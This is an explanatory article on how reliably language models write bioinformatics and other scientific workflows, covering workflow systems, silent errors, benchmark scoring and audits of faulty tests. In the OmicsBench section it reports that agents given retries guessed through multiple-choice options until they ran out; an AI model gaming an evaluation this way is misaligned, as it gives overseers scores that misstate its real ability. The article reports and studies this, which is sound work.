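# Reliability of scientific workflows written by large language models

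## Scientific workflows and how a language model writes one

A scientific workflow, or pipeline, is a fixed series of computing steps that turns raw data into a scientific result, with each step using the output of earlier ones. Biologists use workflows to turn files from a DNA sequencing machine into a table of active genes, and earth scientists use them to turn satellite images into a record of how vegetation has changed. Until recently, people wrote workflows by hand. Many researchers now ask a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write the workflow, and some let it run the whole analysis. The resulting workflow may lack a step, crash, or finish with a wrong result and no error message. Since 2023, researchers have been measuring how often these failures happen, mostly in bioinformatics, the analysis of biological data by computer.

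Developers usually draw a workflow as a directed acyclic graph, in which boxes represent tasks and following the arrows between them never leads back to the same task. *Large Language Models to the Rescue* (Sänger, De Mecquenem and colleagues, 2023) defines an arrow between two tasks as meaning that the second uses the output of the first as its input.

Biologists use one such workflow to find which genes a drug makes more or less active. It starts from sequencing reads, which are short stretches of genetic code read by a machine from the RNA in each sample. One program checks the quality of the reads, and another trims away unreliable ends. An alignment program then finds where each read came from in a reference genome. A counting program adds up the reads that fall within each gene, and a statistics program compares the counts of treated and untreated samples. In the workflow's graph, arrows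 connect the steps for each sample in a chain, so six samples give six chains that meet at the statistics step. Because the arrows never form a loop, software can work out from the graph alone which steps can start now and which can run at the same time.

Some workflows have loops. Suter, Coleman and colleagues (2025), in *A Terminology for Scientific Workflow Systems*, define workflows broadly enough to include cycles, branches and points where a person steps in. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, gives the example of a simulation whose results go to a trained model, which picks the settings for the next simulation. The bioinformatics studies of LLMs mostly cover acyclic workflows.

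### What a workflow has to specify

A computer can't run a workflow from the names of its steps alone. Suter and colleagues distinguish an abstract description, which gives the structure of the graph and the general kind of data that flows through it, from a concrete one, which sets every parameter and is ready to run on a particular system. A request to an LLM, such as "find the genes that respond to this drug", is usually even less specific than an abstract description, so the model has to fill in all the missing details to produce a concrete workflow.

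In the gene example, the workflow must specify the format of the input files and whether the reads are single or paired. It needs a particular release of the reference genome and a list of gene positions from the same release. It must specify the version of each program, since options change between versions, and parameters such as the quality score below which the trimming program cuts. Where the workflow sets no value, the program uses its default, which its developers chose without knowing about these samples. The workflow must also suit the computing environment's memory, file system, and, on a shared cluster, the scheduler that assigns jobs. Sänger and colleagues note that differences between clusters often force users to adjust their scripts for each new system.

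Developers use the term "provenance" for the record of a workflow's design and execution. Suter and colleagues divide it into prospective provenance, which covers the design, settings and infrastructure, and retrospective provenance, which covers what happened to the data in a particular run. Comparing the two can reveal that a run departed from its plan, but not that the plan was wrong for the data.

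### Galaxy, Nextflow and Snakemake

A workflow system is software that describes, runs and records workflows. It handles mechanics such as starting tasks in the right order, moving files and retrying failed jobs, and leaves the scientific choices to the workflow's author. Three systems appear often in the research on LLMs.

Galaxy runs in a web browser, where users choose tools from a menu and connect them on a canvas without programming. *Galaxy for accessible, reproducible, and collaborative data analyses* (Afgan, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 650,000 registered users, nearly 20,000 of them active in a given month, and nearly 11,000 tools. Nextflow and Snakemake are for people who program. Their users write workflows as text, in small languages that extend the general-purpose languages Groovy and Python respectively, as *An Empirical Investigation on the Challenges in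 Scientific Workflow Systems Development* (2024) explains. An LLM therefore has to produce a program file for Nextflow or Snakemake, while for Galaxy it may produce only a list of tools and settings that the user then assembles by hand.

Writing a workflow also differs from ordinary programming in ways that could make it harder for a model. Sänger and colleagues observe that workflow scripts consist mostly of calls to outside tools and that there are few public examples to learn from. In October 2023, they counted 55 released workflows in Nextflow's main community collection.

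That collection is nf-core, which began in 2018. *Empowering bioinformatics communities with Nextflow and nf-core* (Langer, Amaral and colleagues, 2025) reports that it had 124 pipelines and more than 1,400 modules, each of which wraps a single tool function. A module bundles its tool with the software that the tool depends on, so one pipeline can include programs with conflicting requirements. Every pipeline also comes with a small dataset, on which automatic tests run whenever someone proposes a change. Galaxy's nearest counterpart is the Galaxy Training Network, a library of more than 500 tutorials, and the Galaxy community also keeps a separate repository of peer-reviewed workflows. Researchers who test LLMs often take reference workflows, which experts wrote and reviewed, from these sources and compare the generated workflows against them. *From Prompt to Pipeline* (Alam and Roy, 2025)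 used both nf-core and the Galaxy Training Network in this way.

Human-written workflows are a less reliable standard for comparison than one might think. Langer and colleagues cite a study in which 83% of nf-core pipelines ran automatically without crashing, nearly four times the rate in other catalogues. This means that roughly four in five human-written workflows in those other catalogues failed to do so.

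### One-shot generation and agents

A language model can write a workflow once, without running it, which is called one-shot generation. Alternatively, it can work as an agent, which can run commands, read the results and revise its work.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) compares one-shot generation with agents on finite element analysis, a method that engineers use to calculate, for example, how a structure bends under load. In the one-shot condition, the model gives a single response, with no tools and no chance to revise. The agents run their code, inspect the results and try again, for up to 200 rounds. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the agent's loop in more detail. The agent reads the task, forms a plan, issues a command, observes the result and updates its record of where things stand. It repeats this, sometimes for dozens of commands, until it judges the task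 complete or its budget runs out.

The two methods differ mostly in the information available to the model. A one-shot model has only the request and what it retains from training. It has not inspected the data files or the cluster, so it must guess whether the reads are paired and which version of the alignment program is installed, unless the user mentions these details. An agent can open the files, list the installed software and read the error message when a guess is wrong.

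The simplest example is the agent in *Descriptive Execution of HPC Applications and Workflows* (2026), which builds Snakemake workflows from a catalogue of ready-made steps. It adds one step, runs it, and tries again if the step fails. The researchers had it build a workflow for variant calling (finding where a genome differs from the reference) 20 times and compared the results with those of a handwritten pipeline. Writing a workflow in Galaxy involves more tasks. *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists exploring the data, building the graph, connecting inputs to steps, monitoring the run, debugging failures and checking that the outputs make biological sense.

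Error messages differ from the other items because they are feedback about execution, and a workflow can be wrong without producing one. The rules for when an agent may stop reflect this. In one set-up for finite element analysis, the agent may submit its code once its latest run has returned exit code 0, which signals that the program finished without an error. A stricter set-up requires a suite of passing tests and a tester's approval. Some facts are also missing from the files an agent can open. If nobody recorded which laboratory kit was used to prepare the samples, an agent may be able to infer it from the data, but only if it checks.

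Practice has moved from chat to agents in about three years. In 2023 Sänger and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5, through conversation alone. Four domain experts judged its answers about five workflows from their own work. ChatGPT explained the workflows well but did worse when it had to swap one tool for another or extend a partial workflow. By 2025 Alam and Roy were asking chat models for entire workflows. In 2026 Shaked and Nagisetty's *OmicsBench* gave agents 97 analyses, each on the scale of a research study and made up of dependent subtasks. The slowest agent averaged 3.6 hours per analysis. Without feedback on their answers, the agents had mean scores of 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1. These tasks are far harder than ChatGPT's in 2023, so the scores are little help in judging how much the models have improved. But agents that can work alone for hours still get a large part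 of such an analysis wrong. Meanwhile, Galaxy's developers are building connections that let outside AI systems operate Galaxy directly.

### Complete, executable, correct

It is more precise to ask whether a generated workflow is complete, executable and correct than whether it works. A workflow is complete if it includes every step, input and setting that the analysis needs. It is executable if it runs to the end on the intended system. It is correct if its result is scientifically right within a stated tolerance.

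A workflow can be complete, executable or correct without being all three. One that skips trimming is incomplete but will often run anyway, and one that includes every step may stop immediately because the cluster lacks a program it needs. Workflows that are complete and executable but incorrect are the troublesome case.

Suppose the counting program in the gene example needs a setting for which of the two DNA strands the reads should match, which depends on the laboratory kit. The model writes a workflow with all its steps but sets the strand to "forward" when the laboratory used a "reverse" kit. Every program receives a valid value and writes a valid file, but the counting program discards most of the reads that belong to each gene and keeps a few from the opposite strand. The statistics program then compares these reads as though they measured gene activity, so the final table is wrong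 even though it has gene names and p-values in the right columns. A biologist who looked at the share of reads counted would probably notice. The workflow system would not stop the run. As *BaseCamp* (2026) points out about quality thresholds, a workflow manager executes whatever value it is given without checking whether the value suits the sample. A mistake like this, which changes the result without causing an error message, is called a silent error.

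Code can run far more often than it gives the right answer. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), coding agents had to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. Given only the task, they produced code that ran in 71 of 90 attempts and gave exactly the right answer in 25. When the researchers added metadata, which describes the data, the code ran in 69 attempts and gave exactly the right answer in 46. Official statistics are quite different from gene counts, and an exact match is a strict standard, but the result fits the strand example. The agents could usually write working code without the metadata, but many of them lacked knowledge of the data.

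### Verification and validation

Engineers also use an older pair of terms, verification and validation, that cuts across these. NASA's *IV&V Overview*, an introduction to the independent checking of software, summarises verification as "Are we building the product right?" and validation as "Are we building the right product?" Verification compares software with its written requirements, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. If the written requirements for the gene workflow specify "forward", the workflow with the wrong strand setting passes verification. It fails validation when someone runs it on the laboratory's own samples and compares the output with genes whose behaviour they already know.

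Much of the checking behind public workflows is verification. nf-core's *Reviewing pipeline releases* asks reviewers to look at reproducibility, reporting, documentation and use of the shared template, and to concentrate on the general guidelines "rather than the scientific accuracy of the analysis". Reviewers do not need to be experts in the field. In *Before you release*, nf-core allows one review to come from the team that developed the pipeline but strongly recommends an outsider for the second. When a study uses an nf-core pipeline as its reference workflow, the pipeline's scientific authority therefore comes more from the people who wrote it and the laboratories that use it than from the release review.

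Users are responsible for validating the workflows they run. In its guidance on regulation, nf-core offers test results and quality metrics for each release, but says that every institution must still validate the pipeline in its own environment and with its own data. This check is an expert validation if the person doing it knows the domain, checks the workflow against a stated use and records the evidence.

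Even an expert may not have a known correct output to check a pipeline's results against. Forer and Schönherr (2025), in *Improving the reliability, quality, and maintainability of bioinformatics pipelines with nf-test*, call this the oracle problem and note that many pipelines apply complex algorithms to large datasets for which no clear gold standard exists. Their testing tool, nf-test, partly addresses the problem. It can store a snapshot of a pipeline's output and fail the test when a later output differs. This catches accidental changes, but if the output was already wrong when the developer took the snapshot, the test will keep passing.

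## How completeness and correctness are measured

The oracle problem also affects researchers who test language models, because they need something to compare a generated workflow with before they can score it. They have used expert-written workflows, experts' opinions, successful runs, published results and the judgement of other models. Each detects some mistakes and misses others, so the same score can mean different things. A score of 90% may mean that nine in ten steps produced a file, or that nine in ten answers were right.

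### Reference workflows and expert ratings

The simplest way to check completeness is to compare the generated workflow with a reference workflow and look for what is missing. Alam and Roy did this with five Galaxy Training Network tutorials and five nf-core pipelines. They first carried out each reference workflow themselves, then rated the generated versions by hand for completeness, correctness and usability. One researcher had more than five years of experience with workflow systems, and the other had more than nine.

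Comparing a generated workflow with a tutorial requires no data or cluster, and it immediately reveals a missing trimming step. It is much worse at catching wrong settings. A tutorial's settings suit its own samples, so a generated workflow can match all of them and still have the wrong strand setting for someone else's samples.

A step-by-step comparison can also make a good workflow look incomplete. *BioAgent Bench* (Fa, Čuljak and colleagues, 2026) points out that there are several valid ways to do variant calling. One is GATK, whose standard pipeline has multiple steps, and another is DeepVariant, which relies on a deep learning model. A DeepVariant workflow would appear to have gaps if it were checked against the steps of a GATK reference, but an expert would recognise it as a valid alternative. This is a good reason to have experts rate workflows, although expert rating is slow and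 experts don't always agree.

Alam and Roy's ratings also depend on how they prompted the models. They started with a plain instruction and used more elaborate prompts only if the workflow fell short. A model therefore had up to three attempts, and someone who knew the answer decided whether it needed another. A researcher with no reference workflow can't judge attempts that way, and would probably get somewhat worse results.

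### Running the workflow

Running a workflow directly tests whether it executes, and catches misspelled options and missing programs that a reader could easily overlook. But the outcome also depends on the computer. In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested models on SciCode, a set of research problems from physics, biology and other sciences that a model solves by writing numerical code. They ran every solution in two installations of the Python libraries NumPy and SciPy, and accepted it if it passed in either. For each model, this prevented 7 to 9 of the 287 subproblems from failing only because of library versions.

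Practical limits also restrict what a test can cover. Fa and colleagues kept only tasks that run in under four hours and within 48 GB of memory, which favours work on small organisms over, for example, human sequencing.

A successful run leaves correctness open, as the Eurostat test showed, so researchers also have to look at what the workflow produced.

### Comparing artifacts with published ones

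OmicsBench and another bioinformatics test, BixBench3, start from published studies. The agent gets a study's data, and a program compares the artifacts the agent produces with the study's results. The two tests score this comparison differently.

In OmicsBench, the agent writes an answer file for each subtask. Programs called graders each compare one field of the file with an answer key and give a score between 0 and 1. Shaked and Nagisetty wrote 58 graders for different kinds of answer. The gene graders look names up in a database, so they accept PD-L1 where the key has CD274, another name for the same gene. Another grader handles enrichment analysis, which finds the biological processes that a list of genes has in common. It ignores the order of the results and compares p-values on a logarithmic scale.

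Each subtask's score is the mean of its grader scores, and the task score is the mean of its subtask scores. If a task has four subtasks that score 0.8, 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the task scores 2.4 / 4 = 0.6. This average doesn't show which subtasks scored low. If the 0.1 is for the table that the researcher wanted, the analysis has failed regardless of the other scores.

Shaked and Nagisetty also ran the test with retries. An answer that scores below 0.7 goes back to the agent, which has three attempts in all, and the best attempt counts. They chose 0.7 because a threshold of 1 would fail a list with a single extra gene, and one of 0.5 or lower would pass answers that are mostly wrong. Retries make the score harder to interpret, since an agent that learns it has failed can try something else. On multiple-choice subtasks, the researchers noticed agents guessing until they ran out of options. They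 therefore treat the gains from retries as an upper limit on how much feedback helps.

Koch, Wassie and colleagues (2026), in *BixBench3*, use a pass mark. They score each artifact on one or more of four metrics, depending on what it contains:

- Row and column recovery is an F1 score for identifiers such as gene names. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the agent's entries are in the published artifact, and how many of the published entries the agent found. Both missing and extra genes lower it.
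- Numerical agreement is Lin's concordance correlation coefficient. If every value is exactly double the published one, the ordinary correlation is a perfect 1, but Lin's coefficient is lower because the scale is wrong.
- Label agreement is an F1 score for each category, such as a cell type, averaged over the categories. A rare cell type counts as much as a common one.
- Interval recovery is an F1 score for regions of the genome, in which a region counts as found if it overlaps the published one by enough.

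The artifact score is the product of the metrics that apply. A table of gene activity with 0.95 for its genes, 1 for its samples and 0.9 for its values scores 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855. The pass mark is 0.80, so it passes. A table with 0.9 for each would score 0.729 and fail. A missing or unreadable file scores 0. The task score is the share of artifacts that pass, so if the four scores in the OmicsBench example belonged to BixBench3 artifacts, two would pass and the task would score 0.5.

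The pass mark is based on expert ratings. Experts rated 25 artifacts, all from the model GLM 5.2, from 1 to 5 for how well each kept the biological meaning of the published version. A 4 meant that there were real differences but that they did not overturn the main interpretation. Koch and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.80, the mean score of the artifacts rated 4 or 5. Scores rose fairly closely with ratings (a Spearman correlation of 0.76), so the score does track what experts care about. But because the pass mark is a mean, some artifacts that the experts accepted must fall below it unless they all scored the same, so it is probably a bit strict.

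The grading program is strict about format. In one task, Claude Opus 5 replaced the required column names with its own, and the program counted those columns as missing. Format errors in three of the 20 tasks left the model seventh out of 13. Without those tasks, it came second. A biologist could probably have read the renamed table easily, but the next program in a pipeline might have failed to.

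### Valid methods that score low

An agent can also lose marks for a reasonable scientific choice. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a question from BixBench, an earlier set of 205 bioinformatics tasks, that required comparing gene activity between disease and control samples. The reference program also adjusted for sex, which the question did not mention. An agent that compared the two groups without that adjustment could get a different answer and fail, despite following the question.

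Koch and colleagues avoid this by prescribing the method. Each BixBench3 prompt specifies the tools, parameters, comparisons and filtering rules to use, following the original paper. If an agent's table then differs from the published one, the agent has more likely made a mistake than used another valid method. This means BixBench3 doesn't test whether an agent would choose a suitable method itself, as it must when a request is vague. Any errors in the original papers also stay in the answer key, so an agent can fail even when its result is better than the paper's.

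Evaluators can also test the choice of method with simulated data, because whoever generates the data knows the true answer. *GeneBench-Pro* takes this approach, with problems that require 3 to 13 dependent statistical decisions, by Koch and colleagues' count. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and checked, among other things, whether the target answer was identifiable. However, simulated data contain only the difficulties that their designers thought of.

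### Language models as graders

Fa and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5.1, as the grader to allow for different valid routes without having an expert inspect every run. For each run of BioAgent Bench, the grader receives the task, the expected result, the agent's result, and the names of the folders and files the agent produced. It estimates how many steps the task requires and how many the agent completed. The completion rate is the percentage of required steps completed.

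The grader's instructions include the line "Prioritize evaluation of the pipeline completion over the correctness of the results." The grader records whether the final result matches the expected one in a separate yes-or-no field, which doesn't count toward the completion rate. Claude Opus 4.5's completion rate of 100% therefore means that the grader found evidence of every step, not that every result was right. The gene workflow with the wrong strand setting could easily score 100% too, because it would have a folder for each step and a final table in the requested format, and the grader doesn't see the contents of the intermediate files.

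Fa and colleagues call completion "necessary but insufficient" as a measure of success. They also warn that the grader can reward work that only looks plausible and can accept a different number of steps from run to run.

Much of the evidence on model graders concerns their consistency, which does not establish that their judgements are correct. In *SciVisAgentBench* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis and visualisation, three language models agreed with one another more than the 12 human experts did. Shaked and Nagisetty used a language model to label the causes of failure, but not to score answers. They had it label the same 100 failed attempts twice, and the two sets of labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They did not compare the labels with a human's.

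*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compares models with experts, although on research plans rather than workflows. Across 100 samples, the best model, GPT-5-Thinking, had the same overall preference as the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, which is only moderate agreement. The models were stricter than the experts about whether a plan met individual criteria, whereas Fa and colleagues worry about a grader that is too generous. It is therefore risky to correct a model grader's errors by assuming they are all in the same direction.

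### Faults in the tests

Errors in the tests themselves can change what researchers conclude about the models. By mid-2026 the best models were scoring around 60% on SciCode's subproblems, and GPT-5.6 Sol had only tied its predecessor. Hu and colleagues checked all 65 test problems and found 263 defects. They corrected 262 and dropped the one problem they could not repair, because its specification did not lead to a unique answer.

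Of the 262 defects, 177 took knowledge of physics or mathematics to detect. The other 85 were surface faults such as typing errors and broken cross-references. Most of the defects (192) made the test reject correct solutions, and 150 of these were scientific. Only 8 made the test too lenient, and the remaining 62 were neutral.

The most common scientific defect, with 77 cases, was a convention that the reference solution followed but the problem did not state. In one problem, the model had to split a matrix into two factors. The calculation can validly finish in two ways that differ in the sign of one column, but the test accepted only one. Another problem had a sign error in the reference formula. One test required agreement to one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than standard computer arithmetic can deliver, so correct programs failed.

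A single bad subproblem did a lot of damage, because SciCode counts a problem as solved only if all its subproblems pass. Hu and colleagues tested twelve models on the 64 remaining problems before and after the corrections:

| Model | Subproblems, original (%) | Subproblems, corrected (%) | Whole problems, original (%) | Whole problems, corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.2 | 98.3 | 23.4 | 92.2 |
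| GPT-5.5 | 55.7 | 95.1 | 20.3 | 90.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.5 | 97.2 | 17.2 | 87.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.6 | 92.0 | 18.8 | 84.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2 | 89.5 | 23.4 | 81.2 |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 51.9 | 89.9 | 26.6 | 79.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.0 | 92.3 | 25.0 | 78.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 50.2 | 90.2 | 17.2 | 78.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 59.9 | 91.3 | 23.4 | 76.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.3 | 89.2 | 21.9 | 76.6 |
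| GLM-5.2 | 50.2 | 84.3 | 15.6 | 70.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | 45.3 | 83.7 | 9.4 | 68.8 |

Most of these scores come from single runs, so small gaps between models mean little, but every model gained at least 29 points on subproblems, which is far too much to be noise. Hu and colleagues also did all the reviewing themselves, though they have published each correction with its reason so that others can check it. A low score on an unaudited test is therefore weak evidence that models can't do the science.

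The corrected scores are for very well-specified requests. The problems now include the conventions they depend on, and the models also received background text written by experts. When the researchers withheld the background from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, the share of whole problems the models solved fell from 78–91% to 52–66%. The lower range is probably closer to what a scientist with a short request would get, although SciCode tests single coding problems and not long workflows.

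Bioinformatics tests have similar faults. Tu and colleagues report that independent experts reviewed 50 BixBench questions and revised 17 of them. Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report*, found BixBench answers that depended on a database version, or on a sample-filtering rule that the question did not mention. Tu and colleagues also found 12 defects that the test's creators confirmed in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from several sciences. One task asked for a list of drugs in SMILES, a text notation for chemical structures, but its grading script checked for the drugs' ordinary names. Tests outside science have similar problems. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), an audit of a data-engineering test, found scripts that penalised correct outputs and reference values that no reasonable reading of the task could produce.

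Tu and colleagues found their defects by having language models check each question, its reference program and its grading script for contradictions. On the 50 BixBench questions, the experts' revisions addressed 24 issues. Five models together identified 20 of them, for less than $15, while the best single model identified 13. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its own method found 14 of 21 issues that a test's maintainers had fixed independently. Such audits still need an expert to sort the output, since Tu and colleagues' five models produced 383 findings, many of them minor or duplicates. But all five models noticed one fault that the expert reviewers had missed. A reference program dropped two samples, which the question didn't mention, so an agent that analysed the whole dataset could be marked wrong.

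## Missing steps and missing settings

A test score shows how much of a workflow is missing but not which parts. Alam and Roy described the missing parts for each of their ten reference workflows, five in Galaxy and five in Nextflow. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since replaced, so the number of omissions is a poor guide to how many a current model would make. The kinds of omission are more informative, because many involve facts missing from the request, which a better model would also have to guess or ask about.

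The researchers left every model on its default settings, as a biologist probably would. Before requesting any workflow, they asked each model background questions: nine about workflows in general, six about Galaxy or Nextflow, and several about the biology of each task. They did this partly to prime the models. Some questions named a tool used in the reference workflow for the task that followed, such as "What is Bakta for bacterial genome annotation?" and "What is EPA-NG?" A model that then chose the same tool as the experts may have done so because of the hint.

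After the questions, the researchers gave the models a plain instruction. They used more elaborate prompts for workflows that fell short, first giving the model a role, such as "You are a bioinformatics workflow developer", and then leading it through the task step by step. They used these prompts in three of the 30 combinations of three models and ten workflows, all with GPT-4o.

### What the Galaxy workflows left out

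All three models did well on the simplest task, finding the coding exon with the most single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs) on human chromosome 22. A coding exon is a stretch of a gene that the cell translates into protein, and a SNP is a position where one DNA letter varies between people. All three workflows found the correct exon, which has 27 SNPs in the tutorial's data. GPT-4o's workflow was more complete than the tutorial in one respect. The tutorial's files contain only chromosome 22, but GPT-4o added steps to extract that chromosome from whole-genome files, which researchers are more likely to have.

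The other four tasks produced omissions. A dash in the table means that Alam and Roy reported none.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link peaks in sequencing data to genes | Conversion of chromosome labels | – | – |
| Find overlapping genes on opposite DNA strands | The column that holds the strand, the source of the gene list, the strand options for the overlap step | – | – |
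| Check and clean raw sequencing reads | Tools for long reads | Tools for long reads | – |
| Annotate a bacterial genome | Renaming of sequence headers, merging of outputs, substitutes for tools that Galaxy lacks | – | A substitute for a tool that Galaxy lacks |

Whether a workflow counts as complete can depend on who reads it. In the task about opposite strands, GPT-4o's workflow began by splitting the genes into two files by strand, but it omitted that the strand is in the sixth column of a BED file, the usual table format for genome positions. Gemini's workflow included the exact filter, `c6 == '+'`. The researchers supplied the missing detail themselves and reproduced the tutorial's result, in which about 38% of genes overlap one on the other strand. They therefore accepted GPT-4o's workflow as complete, but noted that a novice might get stuck.

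The missing long-read tools are harder to count as a mistake, because the request was for "raw next-generation sequencing (NGS) data" with no machine specified. The tutorial covers short reads from Illumina machines and long reads from Oxford Nanopore machines, and uses NanoPlot and PycoQC for the long reads. GPT-4o and Gemini covered only the usual short-read tools, but a user with Illumina data would not have needed the others. The researchers credit DeepSeek-V3 with suiting several kinds of machine, although the tools they list for it do not include NanoPlot or PycoQC either.

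Annotating a bacterial genome caused the most trouble. The reference workflow uses Bakta to find genes and three other tools to find plasmids (small DNA molecules separate from the chromosome), integrons (structures that capture genes) and insertion sequences (short pieces of DNA that can move around the genome). It then displays the results in JBrowse, a genome browser. GPT-4o left out the step that renames each sequence's header line to the form the tools need, and gave no instructions for combining the outputs before display. It also recommended ISMapper or MobileElementFinder for the insertion sequences and Trackster for the display, none of which was available in Galaxy. DeepSeek-V3 recommended Infernal, which wasn't available either. An unavailable tool leaves the user with a missing step, because they have to find a replacement and make it work with the files from the previous step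 and those needed for the next. Gemini's workflow was complete and used only tools available in Galaxy.

### The chromosome labels

GPT-4o's omission in the peaks task is worth working through, because a partial repair is more dangerous than no repair. The task comes from the Galaxy Training Network's *From peaks to genes* (2020). Its data come from ChIP-seq, an experiment that finds where a protein attaches to DNA, in this case in mice. Regions where many reads pile up are called peaks, and the aim is to list the genes that the peaks touch. The first row of the peak file begins:

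`1  3660676  3661050`

These are the chromosome, the start and the end. The gene annotation from the University of California, Santa Cruz (UCSC) writes the same chromosome as `chr1`. Most tools that look for overlaps treat labels with and without the `chr` prefix as different chromosomes, according to the Galaxy Training Network's *Why do we change the chromosome names in the Ensembl GTF*. Mice have 19 numbered chromosomes plus X and Y, and the peak file also labels X and Y as 20 and 21.

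The rows below use made-up positions and genes. Each peak lies inside the gene listed in the same row, so a correct workflow should find all three.

| Peak | Gene in the annotation | No conversion | Only "chr" added | Full conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `1 5000 5400` | `chr1 4800 9000` Gene A | `1`: no match | `chr1`: match | `chr1`: match |
| `20 7000 7300` | `chrX 6500 9900` Gene B | `20`: no match | `chr20`: no match | `chrX`: match |
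| `21 2000 2200` | `chrY 1500 4000` Gene C | `21`: no match | `chr21`: no match | `chrY`: match |
| **Genes found** | | **0** | **1** | **3** |

If the workflow doesn't convert the chromosome names, it returns an empty table, which the user will notice. If the user or the model then adds the missing prefix, the table fills with genes from 19 chromosomes and looks normal, but it silently omits every gene on X and Y. A tutorial from ULHPC, the University of Luxembourg's high-performance computing service, adds the prefix first, then replaces `chr20` and `chr21` in separate steps.

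A check of the final answer could easily miss the loss of chromosomes X and Y. The tutorial ends by counting genes per chromosome, and chromosome 11 has the most with or without X and Y. The count for chromosome 11 is also an unreliable reference. The tutorial gives 1,992 genes, but Alam and Roy got 2,164 when they followed it, and the tutorial warns that the count can change when UCSC updates its annotation. The tutorial also has the reader draw a bar chart of all the chromosomes, which would reveal the problem to anyone who looked for X.

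The peak file does not explain what 20 and 21 stand for. The tutorial has the reader look at the last lines of the file, where these labels appear, and takes the meaning of the columns from the manual of HPeak, the program that produced the file. GPT-4o could not open the file, but the request it received included the file name, which contains "hpeak". DeepSeek-V3's response to the same request mentioned that the labels needed converting. Gemini's handling of the labels is less clear. The researchers praise its handling of "format compatibility" and call its workflow valid, but the steps they describe do not include relabelling.

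The relabelling steps are also specific to this data. The tutorial suggests leaving them out when saving the analysis as a reusable workflow, since another peak file may already have the right labels. The Galaxy Training Network's downloadable version of the workflow keeps them. A workflow without these steps can therefore be complete for one file but return nothing for another.

### Settings that nobody specified

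The request for the peaks workflow also left out which release of the mouse genome to use, specifying only "a mouse gene annotation file from UCSC". The tutorial uses the July 2007 release, mm9, because the original study did. Gene positions differ between releases, so a workflow that used gene positions from a later release would run normally but assign some peaks to the wrong genes.

The request also didn't define "target gene". One gene in the annotation runs from position 134,212,701 to 134,230,065 on chromosome 1. The tutorial's search region runs from 2,000 DNA letters before the gene's start to 10,000 after it (134,210,701 to 134,222,701), because proteins that control a gene often attach near its start. A peak at 134,211,000 counts under this setting, but wouldn't if the workflow compared peaks with the gene itself. A peak at 134,225,000 would count only if the workflow used the gene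 itself. According to the tutorial, there is no strict definition of the region to search.

DeepSeek-V3 used a third rule by recommending ChIPseeker, which links each peak to the nearest gene, whereas the tutorial requires an overlap. Unless the user sets a distance limit, the nearest-gene rule can assign a gene to a peak that is far from any gene. Alam and Roy reasonably accepted ChIPseeker as a sound method, but the two rules can produce different gene lists from the same peaks.

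The minimum overlap is also a setting. The Galaxy Training Network's tutorial first uses the tool's default, which requires an overlap of only one DNA letter. Because peaks can be broad, it later switches to the summit of each peak, where the signal is strongest. A workflow that omits the minimum overlap still runs with the default, and a reader who compares only the steps will not notice the omission.

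### The Nextflow results

For Nextflow, Alam and Roy asked the models to outline the modules that a workflow would need, so the answers were mostly plans. They ranked DeepSeek-V3 best overall because it often added sketches of the code and configuration files. They judged all three models' plans sound for four of the five pipelines: basic quality control, downloading public sequencing data, RNA sequencing, and phylogenetic placement, which finds where a new genetic sequence belongs on an existing evolutionary tree. For the fifth, which measures chemical marks on DNA called methylation, GPT-4o gave the right sequence of steps but made up module names.

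The good results partly reflect how much the prompts contained. The one for phylogenetic placement described both of the pipeline's modes and listed the inputs for each, and the researchers then credited every model with capturing both modes. The RNA sequencing prompt listed quality control, trimming, alignment, quantification and differential expression, and all five appeared in every plan. The plans mostly lacked things that the prompts had not mentioned:

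- For RNA sequencing, no model included automatic detection of the strand setting. They also left out the handling of unique molecular identifiers, short tags that help a program recognise copies of the same original molecule.
- For methylation, GPT-4o's second attempt had no presets for two laboratory protocols, RRBS and PBAT, which the nf-core pipeline supports. Gemini's plan did not cover protocol-specific settings either.
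- DeepSeek-V3's plans for methylation and for downloading data lacked containers, which package a program with the software it depends on. Its methylation plan also lacked limits on memory and processors. Gemini specified both for the download pipeline.
- Gemini's plan for phylogenetic placement left out the records that nf-core keeps of each run.

The researchers suggest that the features missing from GPT-4o's RNA sequencing plan might not affect small studies. That is plausible for some features but not for strand detection, because the wrong strand setting does as much damage in a small study as in a large one. A plan could safely leave out automatic strand detection if it required the user to specify which kit the laboratory had used.

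### Whether better prompts repaired the omissions

Alam and Roy conclude that role prompts and step-by-step prompts made the workflows more correct and complete. Only three cases can support this, because the others used just the plain instruction. In each of the three, the new prompt also changed the information given to the model or the task it had to do.

In the peaks task, GPT-4o added the missing conversion after the role prompt. But the researchers had noticed the missing step and written it into that prompt, along with the role. They told the model that the peak file "contains numeric chromosome identifiers" instead of UCSC labels, mentioned 20 and 21, and instructed it to preprocess them. GPT-4o could turn a fact supplied by experts into a working step, which is useful.

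The methylation task is similar. The role prompt included an instruction to use only official modules and give their exact names, and GPT-4o then got the names right. That instruction may well have been enough without the role.

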